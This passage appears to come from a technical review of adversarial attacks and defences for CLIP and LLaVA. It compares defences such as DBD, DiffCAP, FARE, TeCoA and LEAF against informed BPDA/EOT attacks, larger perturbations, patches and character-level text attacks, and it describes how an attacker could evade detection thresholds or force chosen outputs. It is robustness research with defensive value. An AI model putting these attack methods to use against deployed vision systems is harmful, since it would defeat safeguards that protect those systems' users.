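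On the same six datasets, DBD averaged 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 65.1% under Square alone, which is another warning sign. AutoAttack includes Square and counts only images classified correctly under all four attacks, so it should never give the higher figure. The likely explanation is that the attacks targeted undefended CLIP. APGD-CE fooled that model on all but 0.2% of images, so AutoAttack ran Square on almost none. Consistent with this, DBD's accuracy under APGD-CE alone was also 69.8%.

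In an appendix, Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked the complete defence with BPDA and EOT. The table gives the results on Caltech101, an image dataset of general objects.

| Model and budget | Clean images | Attack on undefended CLIP | Attack through DBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 90.1% | 98.7% | 50.8% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 94.8% | 99.4% | 1.3% |

On the ViT-B/16, the defence went from almost total success to almost total failure once the attacker knew about it. The attack kept the embeddings of the altered copies moving in a common direction but turned that direction away from the correct class, so DBD's correction increased the error.

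Liu, Chen and colleagues add that about 81% of the new adversarial images would still have triggered DBD's test for attacked images, so a system could detect and reject them. But they designed their attack only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who knew that the system rejected such images could add a term to the loss to keep the images' scores below the threshold. The researchers also observe that the new images did less harm to undefended CLIP. This might matter to an attacker who doesn't know whether a defence is present, but it doesn't protect a system that uses DBD.

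### DiffCAP

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an attacker who knows the defence in its main tests. The defence, DiffCAP, adds random noise to an image in small steps until the embeddings before and after a step have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. A diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. This takes about 1.1 seconds per image, whereas a fine-tuned encoder adds no computation after training.

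The informed attack ran DiffCAP in full on each image and used BPDA to compute gradients as if DiffCAP had returned the image unchanged. A second version added EOT. The table gives LLaVA-1.5 7B's scores at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first two tests measure captioning, and the last two measure question answering.

| Test | Clean, no defence | Clean, DiffCAP | DiffCAP, uninformed attack | DiffCAP, BPDA | DiffCAP, BPDA and EOT |
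|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 125.9 | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| Flickr30k | 81.7 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| TextVQA | 36.9 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| VQAv2 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |

DiffCAP held up far better than DBD. Its largest drop from the undefended model's score on clean images was 15.2 points, on questions about text in pictures. Of those points, 11.8 were lost even without an attack, apparently because purification removes fine details that the model needs to read text. OpenFlamingo, the other model tested, lost at most 13.3 points.

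The informed attacks in the table also seem weak. On TextVQA, the uninformed attack did more damage than BPDA, although an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Adding EOT made the attack less effective on Flickr30k and VQAv2. To limit computation, Fu and colleagues used only 100 images per dataset, 50 attack steps and three random draws for EOT, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Treating DiffCAP as if it returned its input unchanged is also a rough approximation, because the diffusion model redraws part of the image. More steps, more draws or gradients through the diffusion model might lower the scores considerably. Fu and colleagues report no informed attack on CLIP's zero-shot classification.

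Their theorem doesn't settle whether the defence withstands an attacker who knows it. Under the theorem, enough noise restores the original label if the perturbation is short enough, whatever its direction. If noisy copies of the clean image receive the right label 99% of the time and the runner-up 1%, then with the noise schedule from the experiments, the theorem covers perturbations of length 0.75 at most, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,000 values in an image by 2/255 gives a length of 3.0, so the attacks in the experiments can be well outside the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover the removal of the noise.

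### Should the attacker know the defence?

Liu, Chen and colleagues and both groups led by Malik argue for testing against an attacker who doesn't know the defence, because anyone can download CLIP's weights but a company need not reveal what it does to an image before classifying it. Someone who posts a perturbed picture online, hoping to fool many unknown systems, for example, will probably compute it for the public model. Using one protocol also makes defences easier to compare, and informed attacks on slow defences take a lot of compute.

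Another reason, according to Malik, Naseer and Khan, is that their method uses strong noise only to detect attacks, and the defences it triggers still operate on the original image. This doesn't make the method safer against an informed attacker, who could target the detection step.

An attacker may also learn about a hidden defence. The papers on TTC, DBD, DiffCAP and ReACT-CLIP all link to public code, so an attacker could prepare attacks against each defence and try them on the real system. An employee might reveal the defence, or the attacker might infer it from the system's behaviour. If a system returns its scores, an attacker could run Square against it without knowing which defence it uses. Security engineers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows the design, and keep secret only something replaceable, such as a password. A random draw for each image can serve a similar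 purpose, but DBD was defeated even though it used random draws.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons with fine-tuning. In the tests by Xing, Zhao and Sebe, TTC scored 39.2% and TeCoA scored 26.5%, but the attacker had TeCoA's exact weights when attacking it and did not know that TTC was in use. A company could keep fine-tuned weights secret too.

In the LLaVA tests on COCO captions at 4/255, DiffCAP scored 116.9 against an attacker unaware of the defence. Fu and colleagues compare this with 40.9 for FARE-4 under direct attack. But FARE-4 scored 105.3 when Schlarmann and colleagues tested it on images perturbed to fool the original CLIP. When neither attacker knows about the defence, DiffCAP's lead therefore falls from 76 points to about 12, and much of that remaining lead reflects its higher score on clean images.

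A developer can also use both kinds of defence. Adding TTC to FARE raised its average accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% against an attacker who knew FARE's weights but not TTC. If attackers later learned about TTC and found a way to exploit it, the developer could switch it off and still have FARE's 20.0% accuracy. With the original CLIP model instead of FARE, switching off TTC would leave an accuracy of 2.7%.

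## Attacks unlike those used in training

An attacker who knows about a defence can also choose an attack unlike those used in training. TeCoA and FARE train CLIP's image encoder against only small shifts in colour values, so the attacker may instead use a larger shift, a sticker, a misleading object or a misspelt caption. Robustness carries over to only some of these attacks.

### Larger pixel budgets

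Robustness falls steadily as the perturbation grows beyond the size used in training. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) measured this on CLIP ViT-B/32 with 20 steps of PGD. TeCoA trained at 1/255 averaged 38.9% accuracy over 15 datasets under attack at 1/255, but 8.4% at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised accuracy under the 4/255 attack to 14.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 52.6% to 37.7%. FARE showed the same pattern.

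Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA at two and four times the attack budget used to train TeCoA-4 and FARE-4. The table gives captioning scores on COCO and the share of attacks that made LLaVA output a sentence the attacker chose. The last row shows results for their own model, which they built on Delta-CLIP and trained further on attacked images.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Forced sentence, 8/255 | Forced sentence, 16/255 |
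|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.4 | 2.6 | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA-4 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 0% | 26.7% |
| FARE-4 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 1.7% | 65.0% |
| Delta-CLIP, with adversarial instruction tuning | 95.4 | 81.3 | 0% | 3.3% |

No targeted attack on TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 succeeded at 4/255 in these tests, but that result is little evidence of how well they resist an attacker who accepts a more visible change. TeCoA-4 resisted the largest attacks better than FARE-4, although its captions were worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA relies less on the picture, which would make it harder to steer but also less useful. Delta-CLIP's training included budgets of 8/255, so only the attacks in the last column go beyond its training. Each percentage comes from 60 attacks.

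Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that LLaVA kept only limited robustness at 8/255 with FARE or Sim-CLIP. They blame the requirement that the new embeddings stay close to CLIP's. When they instead trained LLaVA on top of encoders that had been trained from the start on adversarially perturbed web images, scores under strong attack rose by an average of 28 points in captioning and 11.7 in question answering. Part of the gain may come from retraining LLaVA, since the FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders were swapped in without retraining it. The new models also produced much less toxic text when an attacker paired a perturbed image with a harmful request. Their training had included no such attacks, though these were still pixel perturbations, only with a new goal.

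A model can remain fairly accurate on a coarse decision, such as whether a picture is safe, when the attack budget is larger than the one used in training. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 to detect unsafe pictures by comparing them with other images. Its accuracy was above 90% on clean pictures and 75% when attackers used a budget of 8/255 to make unsafe pictures pass as safe. The competing systems fell below 40%.

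### Other distances and patches

The budget ε limits the L∞ distance, the largest change to any colour value. The L2 distance instead measures the overall length of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 3 allows an attacker to change all 150,000 values in a picture by about 2/255 each, or to change 100 values by 0.3 each, which is about 76/255. Training at 4/255 covers the first perturbation but not the second.

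Croce and colleagues tested both distances on a similarity task, in which the model chooses which of two pictures people find more like a third. They attacked the third picture. All the fine-tuned encoders in the table were trained with L∞ perturbations of 4/255. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the NIGHTS dataset.

| Encoder | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
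| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 87.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 89.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 |

Most of the robustness carried over to the L2 attack, and on this task fine-tuning even improved clean accuracy. Results were much worse on BAPPS, a dataset of small, distorted image patches, where FARE on ViT-L/14 kept 14.2% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 4.9% under the L2 attack. How far robustness transfers therefore depends on the encoder and the task as well as the distance.

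A different test gave less encouraging results. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern that is meant to fool a model on any picture. They optimised the patterns on up to 64 other CLIP encoders and then tried them on FARE-2 and TeCoA-2, whose weights the attack never used. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the success rates were:

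| Encoder | L∞, 12/255 | L2 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-2 | 13.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% |
| TeCoA-2 | 6.6% | 27.0% | 95.8% |

The largest version of the attack fooled nine encoders that had not been adversarially fine-tuned 89.7% of the time with L2 perturbations and 96.0% with patches. Fine-tuning therefore gave partial protection against the L2 patterns and none against the patches. The low L∞ figures do not show how often a direct attack could succeed, because an attacker with the encoder's weights can compute a separate perturbation for every picture.

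The patch result needs a caveat because Huang and colleagues set no firm limit on how much of the picture a patch could cover. They instead added a size penalty to the loss and made it three times weaker for the largest attack than for the smallest. Success against ordinary encoders rose from 49.9% to 96.0% between the two, and some of that rise may come from bigger patches. On the two datasets with ten classes, the patches succeeded almost 90% of the time, which is what would happen if every patched picture got the same answer. If a patch hides most of the object, no training could restore the right answer. A fairer test would fix the patch at, say, 5% of the picture and keep it off the object.

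Huang and colleagues note that researchers have trained ordinary classifiers against several kinds of perturbation at once, but that nobody had explored this for CLIP.

### Natural-looking images

No published study appears to have tested TeCoA or FARE on semantic adversarial images like those of Gandelsman and colleagues. There is little reason to expect either method to protect against such images. A perturbation of 4/255 cannot add an elephant to a picture of a cat, so the encoder is never trained on images with a misleading elephant in them.

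FARE may preserve such errors because it trains the encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's embedding of the clean picture. If CLIP places a picture of a cat and an elephant closer to "dog" than to "cat", a FARE encoder that matched CLIP's embedding exactly would do the same. TeCoA trains towards the correct label, so it could in principle unlearn the error, but only if the training photographs contain similar combinations.

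The closest available evidence comes from hard but unaltered photographs. Besides the large losses on ImageNet-A, Wang and colleagues report results on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 68.9% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, compared with 53.4% for FARE-2, 43.9% for FARE-4, 47.6% for TeCoA-2 and 39.6% for TeCoA-4. For both methods, the version trained at the larger budget did worse.

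These photographs are not attacks on the fine-tuned encoders, and many contain no misleading object, so the drop may reflect a general loss of recognition in unfamiliar scenes. Even so, it suggests that training against pixel perturbations can make an encoder less reliable on the kind of picture a semantic attacker would use. An easy direct test would be to run the pipeline of Gandelsman and colleagues on FARE's weights and on the original CLIP's, then compare the success rates.

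### Attacks on broader categories

Pixel attacks can also differ in the kind of error they cause. TeCoA's attack makes the encoder confuse a picture's class with any other class, and the easiest one is usually similar, so a horse might be classified as a zebra. Dong and colleagues instead attack the superclass, the broader category that a class belongs to. Horses and zebras are both equines, so the attack has to make the encoder classify the horse as something other than an equine. They argue that training only on the narrower classes leaves the boundaries between superclasses weak. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* makes a related argument about attacks built from a single caption.

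Their remedy trains on several levels of category at once. For ImageNet, the levels come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. For a picture of a wolf, the captions might name "wolf", "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal". In simplified form, the attack looks for one perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{l=0}^{L}\omega_l\,L_l(x+\delta),\qquad \omega_l=1-\frac{l}{L+1}$$

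Here L_l is the classification loss at level l, and level 0 is the original class. With L = 5, the weights ω fall from 1 for the original class to 1/6 for the most general category. The full method also perturbs the text embeddings and trains the last layer of the text encoder.

The method compares embeddings in hyperbolic space, where volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits a tree of categories, with general categories near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The table gives average percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. The middle row uses the superclasses without the hyperbolic space.

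| Training | Classes, clean | Classes, attacked | Superclasses, clean | Superclasses, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 37.6 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Superclasses, ordinary space | 53.2 | 38.2 | 68.3 | 55.4 |
| Superclasses, hyperbolic space | 62.1 | 42.7 | 71.7 | 57.1 |

The full method made the model better at recognising broad categories, raising superclass accuracy by 9.9 points both with and without an attack. The attack still lowered superclass accuracy by about 14.6 points, as it did for TeCoA. TeCoA was not unusually weak on superclasses, since the attack on ordinary classes lowered its accuracy by 15.0 points. These averages support the method as a better way to train, but they give little support to the claim that superclasses are especially vulnerable.

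Dong and colleagues also tested each kind of attacked image on the other task. Images built to change the superclass lowered TeCoA's accuracy on ordinary classes to 46.6%, a smaller drop than a direct attack caused. The hyperbolic model's accuracy on these images was 63.3%, slightly higher than on clean ones. An effective attack should not raise accuracy, so this part of the test was probably weak or contained an error.

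### Attacks on the text

TeCoA and FARE do not change the text encoder. This matters little in a classifier whose developer writes the captions, or in LLaVA, which does not use CLIP's text encoder. In an image search engine or an image generator, however, users write the text, and an attacker can alter it.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's idea to text with a method called LEAF. The text encoder learns to give an altered sentence S′ the embedding that the original encoder gave the intact sentence S:

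$$L_{\text{LEAF}}(S)=\max_{d(S,S')\le k}\big\|f(S')-f_{\text{org}}(S)\big\|_2^2$$

The distance d counts how many characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other, and training uses k = 1. Text has no small gradient steps to follow, so the attack tries out changes:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the sentence and put a space in each, one at a time.
2. Keep the position where the space moves the embedding furthest.
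3. Try 50 random characters in that position and keep the most harmful one.

The attack used in training takes about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for the stronger attack used in testing. The training attack is not allowed to create a new English word, because replacing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and the encoder should still distinguish the two. Training the text encoder without this rule lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%.

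The table shows results, in percentages, for CLIP ViT-L/14 with each combination of encoders. In the news test, the model sorts articles by topic, and the attacker may change one character.

| Fine-tuned encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image only (FARE) | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text only (LEAF) | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
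| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Fine-tuning one encoder, image or text, did not improve robustness to changes in the other encoder's input. LEAF also protected against larger text changes than those used in its training. With four or more changed characters, the accuracy of the original CLIP and FARE on the news test fell to almost zero, while LEAF remained more accurate than both. In image search on COCO with two changed characters, the version with both encoders fine-tuned ranked the right picture first for 40.2% of queries, compared with 30.7% for the original CLIP.

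Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test an attacker who alters the image and the text together. Such an attack could succeed even if the image and text encoders are each robust, because the effects of the two changes can add up. In a made-up example, the right answer leads by 0.03 in similarity, and each attack can shrink that lead by 0.02. Either attack alone leaves the right answer ahead, but if their effects add, they shrink the lead by 0.04 and change the answer.

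Dong and colleagues tested attacks on both image and text, but not against LEAF. TeCoA's average accuracy was about 35% to 36% under two text attacks and 25% to 26% under two joint attacks. The method Dong and colleagues proposed averaged about 42% and 31%, respectively. Text attacks that replace whole words can also change a sentence's meaning, so some answers counted as errors may be correct for the altered text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided such attacks for this reason, citing a study in which more than half of the altered sentences had changed meaning.

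### Searching again after the repair

The attacker can also rerun the same method on the new weights, for example by repeating the pipeline of Gandelsman and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tried this on a repaired CLIP.

Repairing the known cases might leave the wider weakness in place, partly because there are so many possible links between neurons and words. The descriptions list 128 words for each neuron in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32, which gives more than a million links. Not all of these links are meaningful, but a single run uses just 25 words, so fine-tuning on its pictures covers only a tiny part of them.

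Fine-tuning may also leave the cause of the errors in place, because CLIP has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Fine-tuning can separate "elephant" from "dog", but the network may do this by moving "elephant" to neurons that also represent another concept. The network could also learn a shortcut, such as answering "cat" whenever an elephant appears, which would replace old errors with new ones.

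Repeating the search for failures on ordinary classifiers gave mixed results. Sagar and colleagues found fewer failures among their 125 combinations, but new universal perturbations still changed most answers from the network fine-tuned by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Natural images are probably closer to the second case, because no search can cover them all.

Repeated rounds could still help. In a simple model, each round repairs a share f of the remaining weaknesses and creates g new ones:

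$$W_{n+1}=(1-f)\,W_n+g$$

If each round of fine-tuning repairs a fraction f of the model's weaknesses and adds g new ones, the number of weaknesses settles at g/f. Suppose a model starts with 1,000 weaknesses, and each round repairs 30% of them and adds 30 new ones (invented numbers). About 250 remain after five rounds and 125 after ten, but the total never falls below 100. To get below that, the developer would need a gentler repair that creates fewer new weaknesses, for example by averaging the old and new weights as PAINT does.

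FARE's training can be seen as an extreme version of this loop, with about 20,000 rounds of finding adversarial images and training the model on them. Even ten rounds would be a large project with generated pictures.

The success rate can also fall when just as many adversarial pictures exist as before. Fine-tuning might change the neurons so that a few words no longer describe them well, and the search would then pick poor words and find fewer of these pictures. This would be the counterpart of gradient masking. A developer could check for it by trying a search that does not use neurons.

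### How many attempts an attacker needs

A lower success rate does not protect equally against accidents and attacks. The following calculation is illustrative and assumes that every generated picture is an independent draw. If each picture fools the model with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs about ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, or roughly 3/p when p is small. At 5.7%, the rate Gandelsman and colleagues measured for ships misclassified as trucks, about 51 attempts are enough. If fine-tuning cut the rate to 1% (an invented figure), the attacker would need about 300.

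This would reduce accidental errors from 57 to 10 in every 1,000 pictures of this kind. Overall accuracy would change little, because few ordinary photographs contain such combinations.

Fine-tuning only delays a deliberate attacker who has a copy of the weights, because they can test pictures privately, discard the failures and reuse one that works as often as they like. At NatADiff's speed of 103 seconds per picture, 51 attempts would take one graphics card an hour and a half, and 300 would take less than nine hours. Fine-tuning helps more if the attacker cannot copy the model and the system blocks them after 20 attempts. It would then reduce their chance of success from 69% to 18%.

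Real draws are not independent, because Gandelsman and colleagues made ten pictures from each description, and pictures of the same scene probably tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where a description works either every time or never, 51 pictures would amount to only about five independent attempts and give a 25% chance of success. An attacker can avoid most of this problem by generating one picture per description.

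The same formula gives the required test size. If 100 new pictures all fail to fool the repaired model, the attack's true success rate could still be 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent pictures with no successes, and the result would apply only to that pair of classes and that search method.
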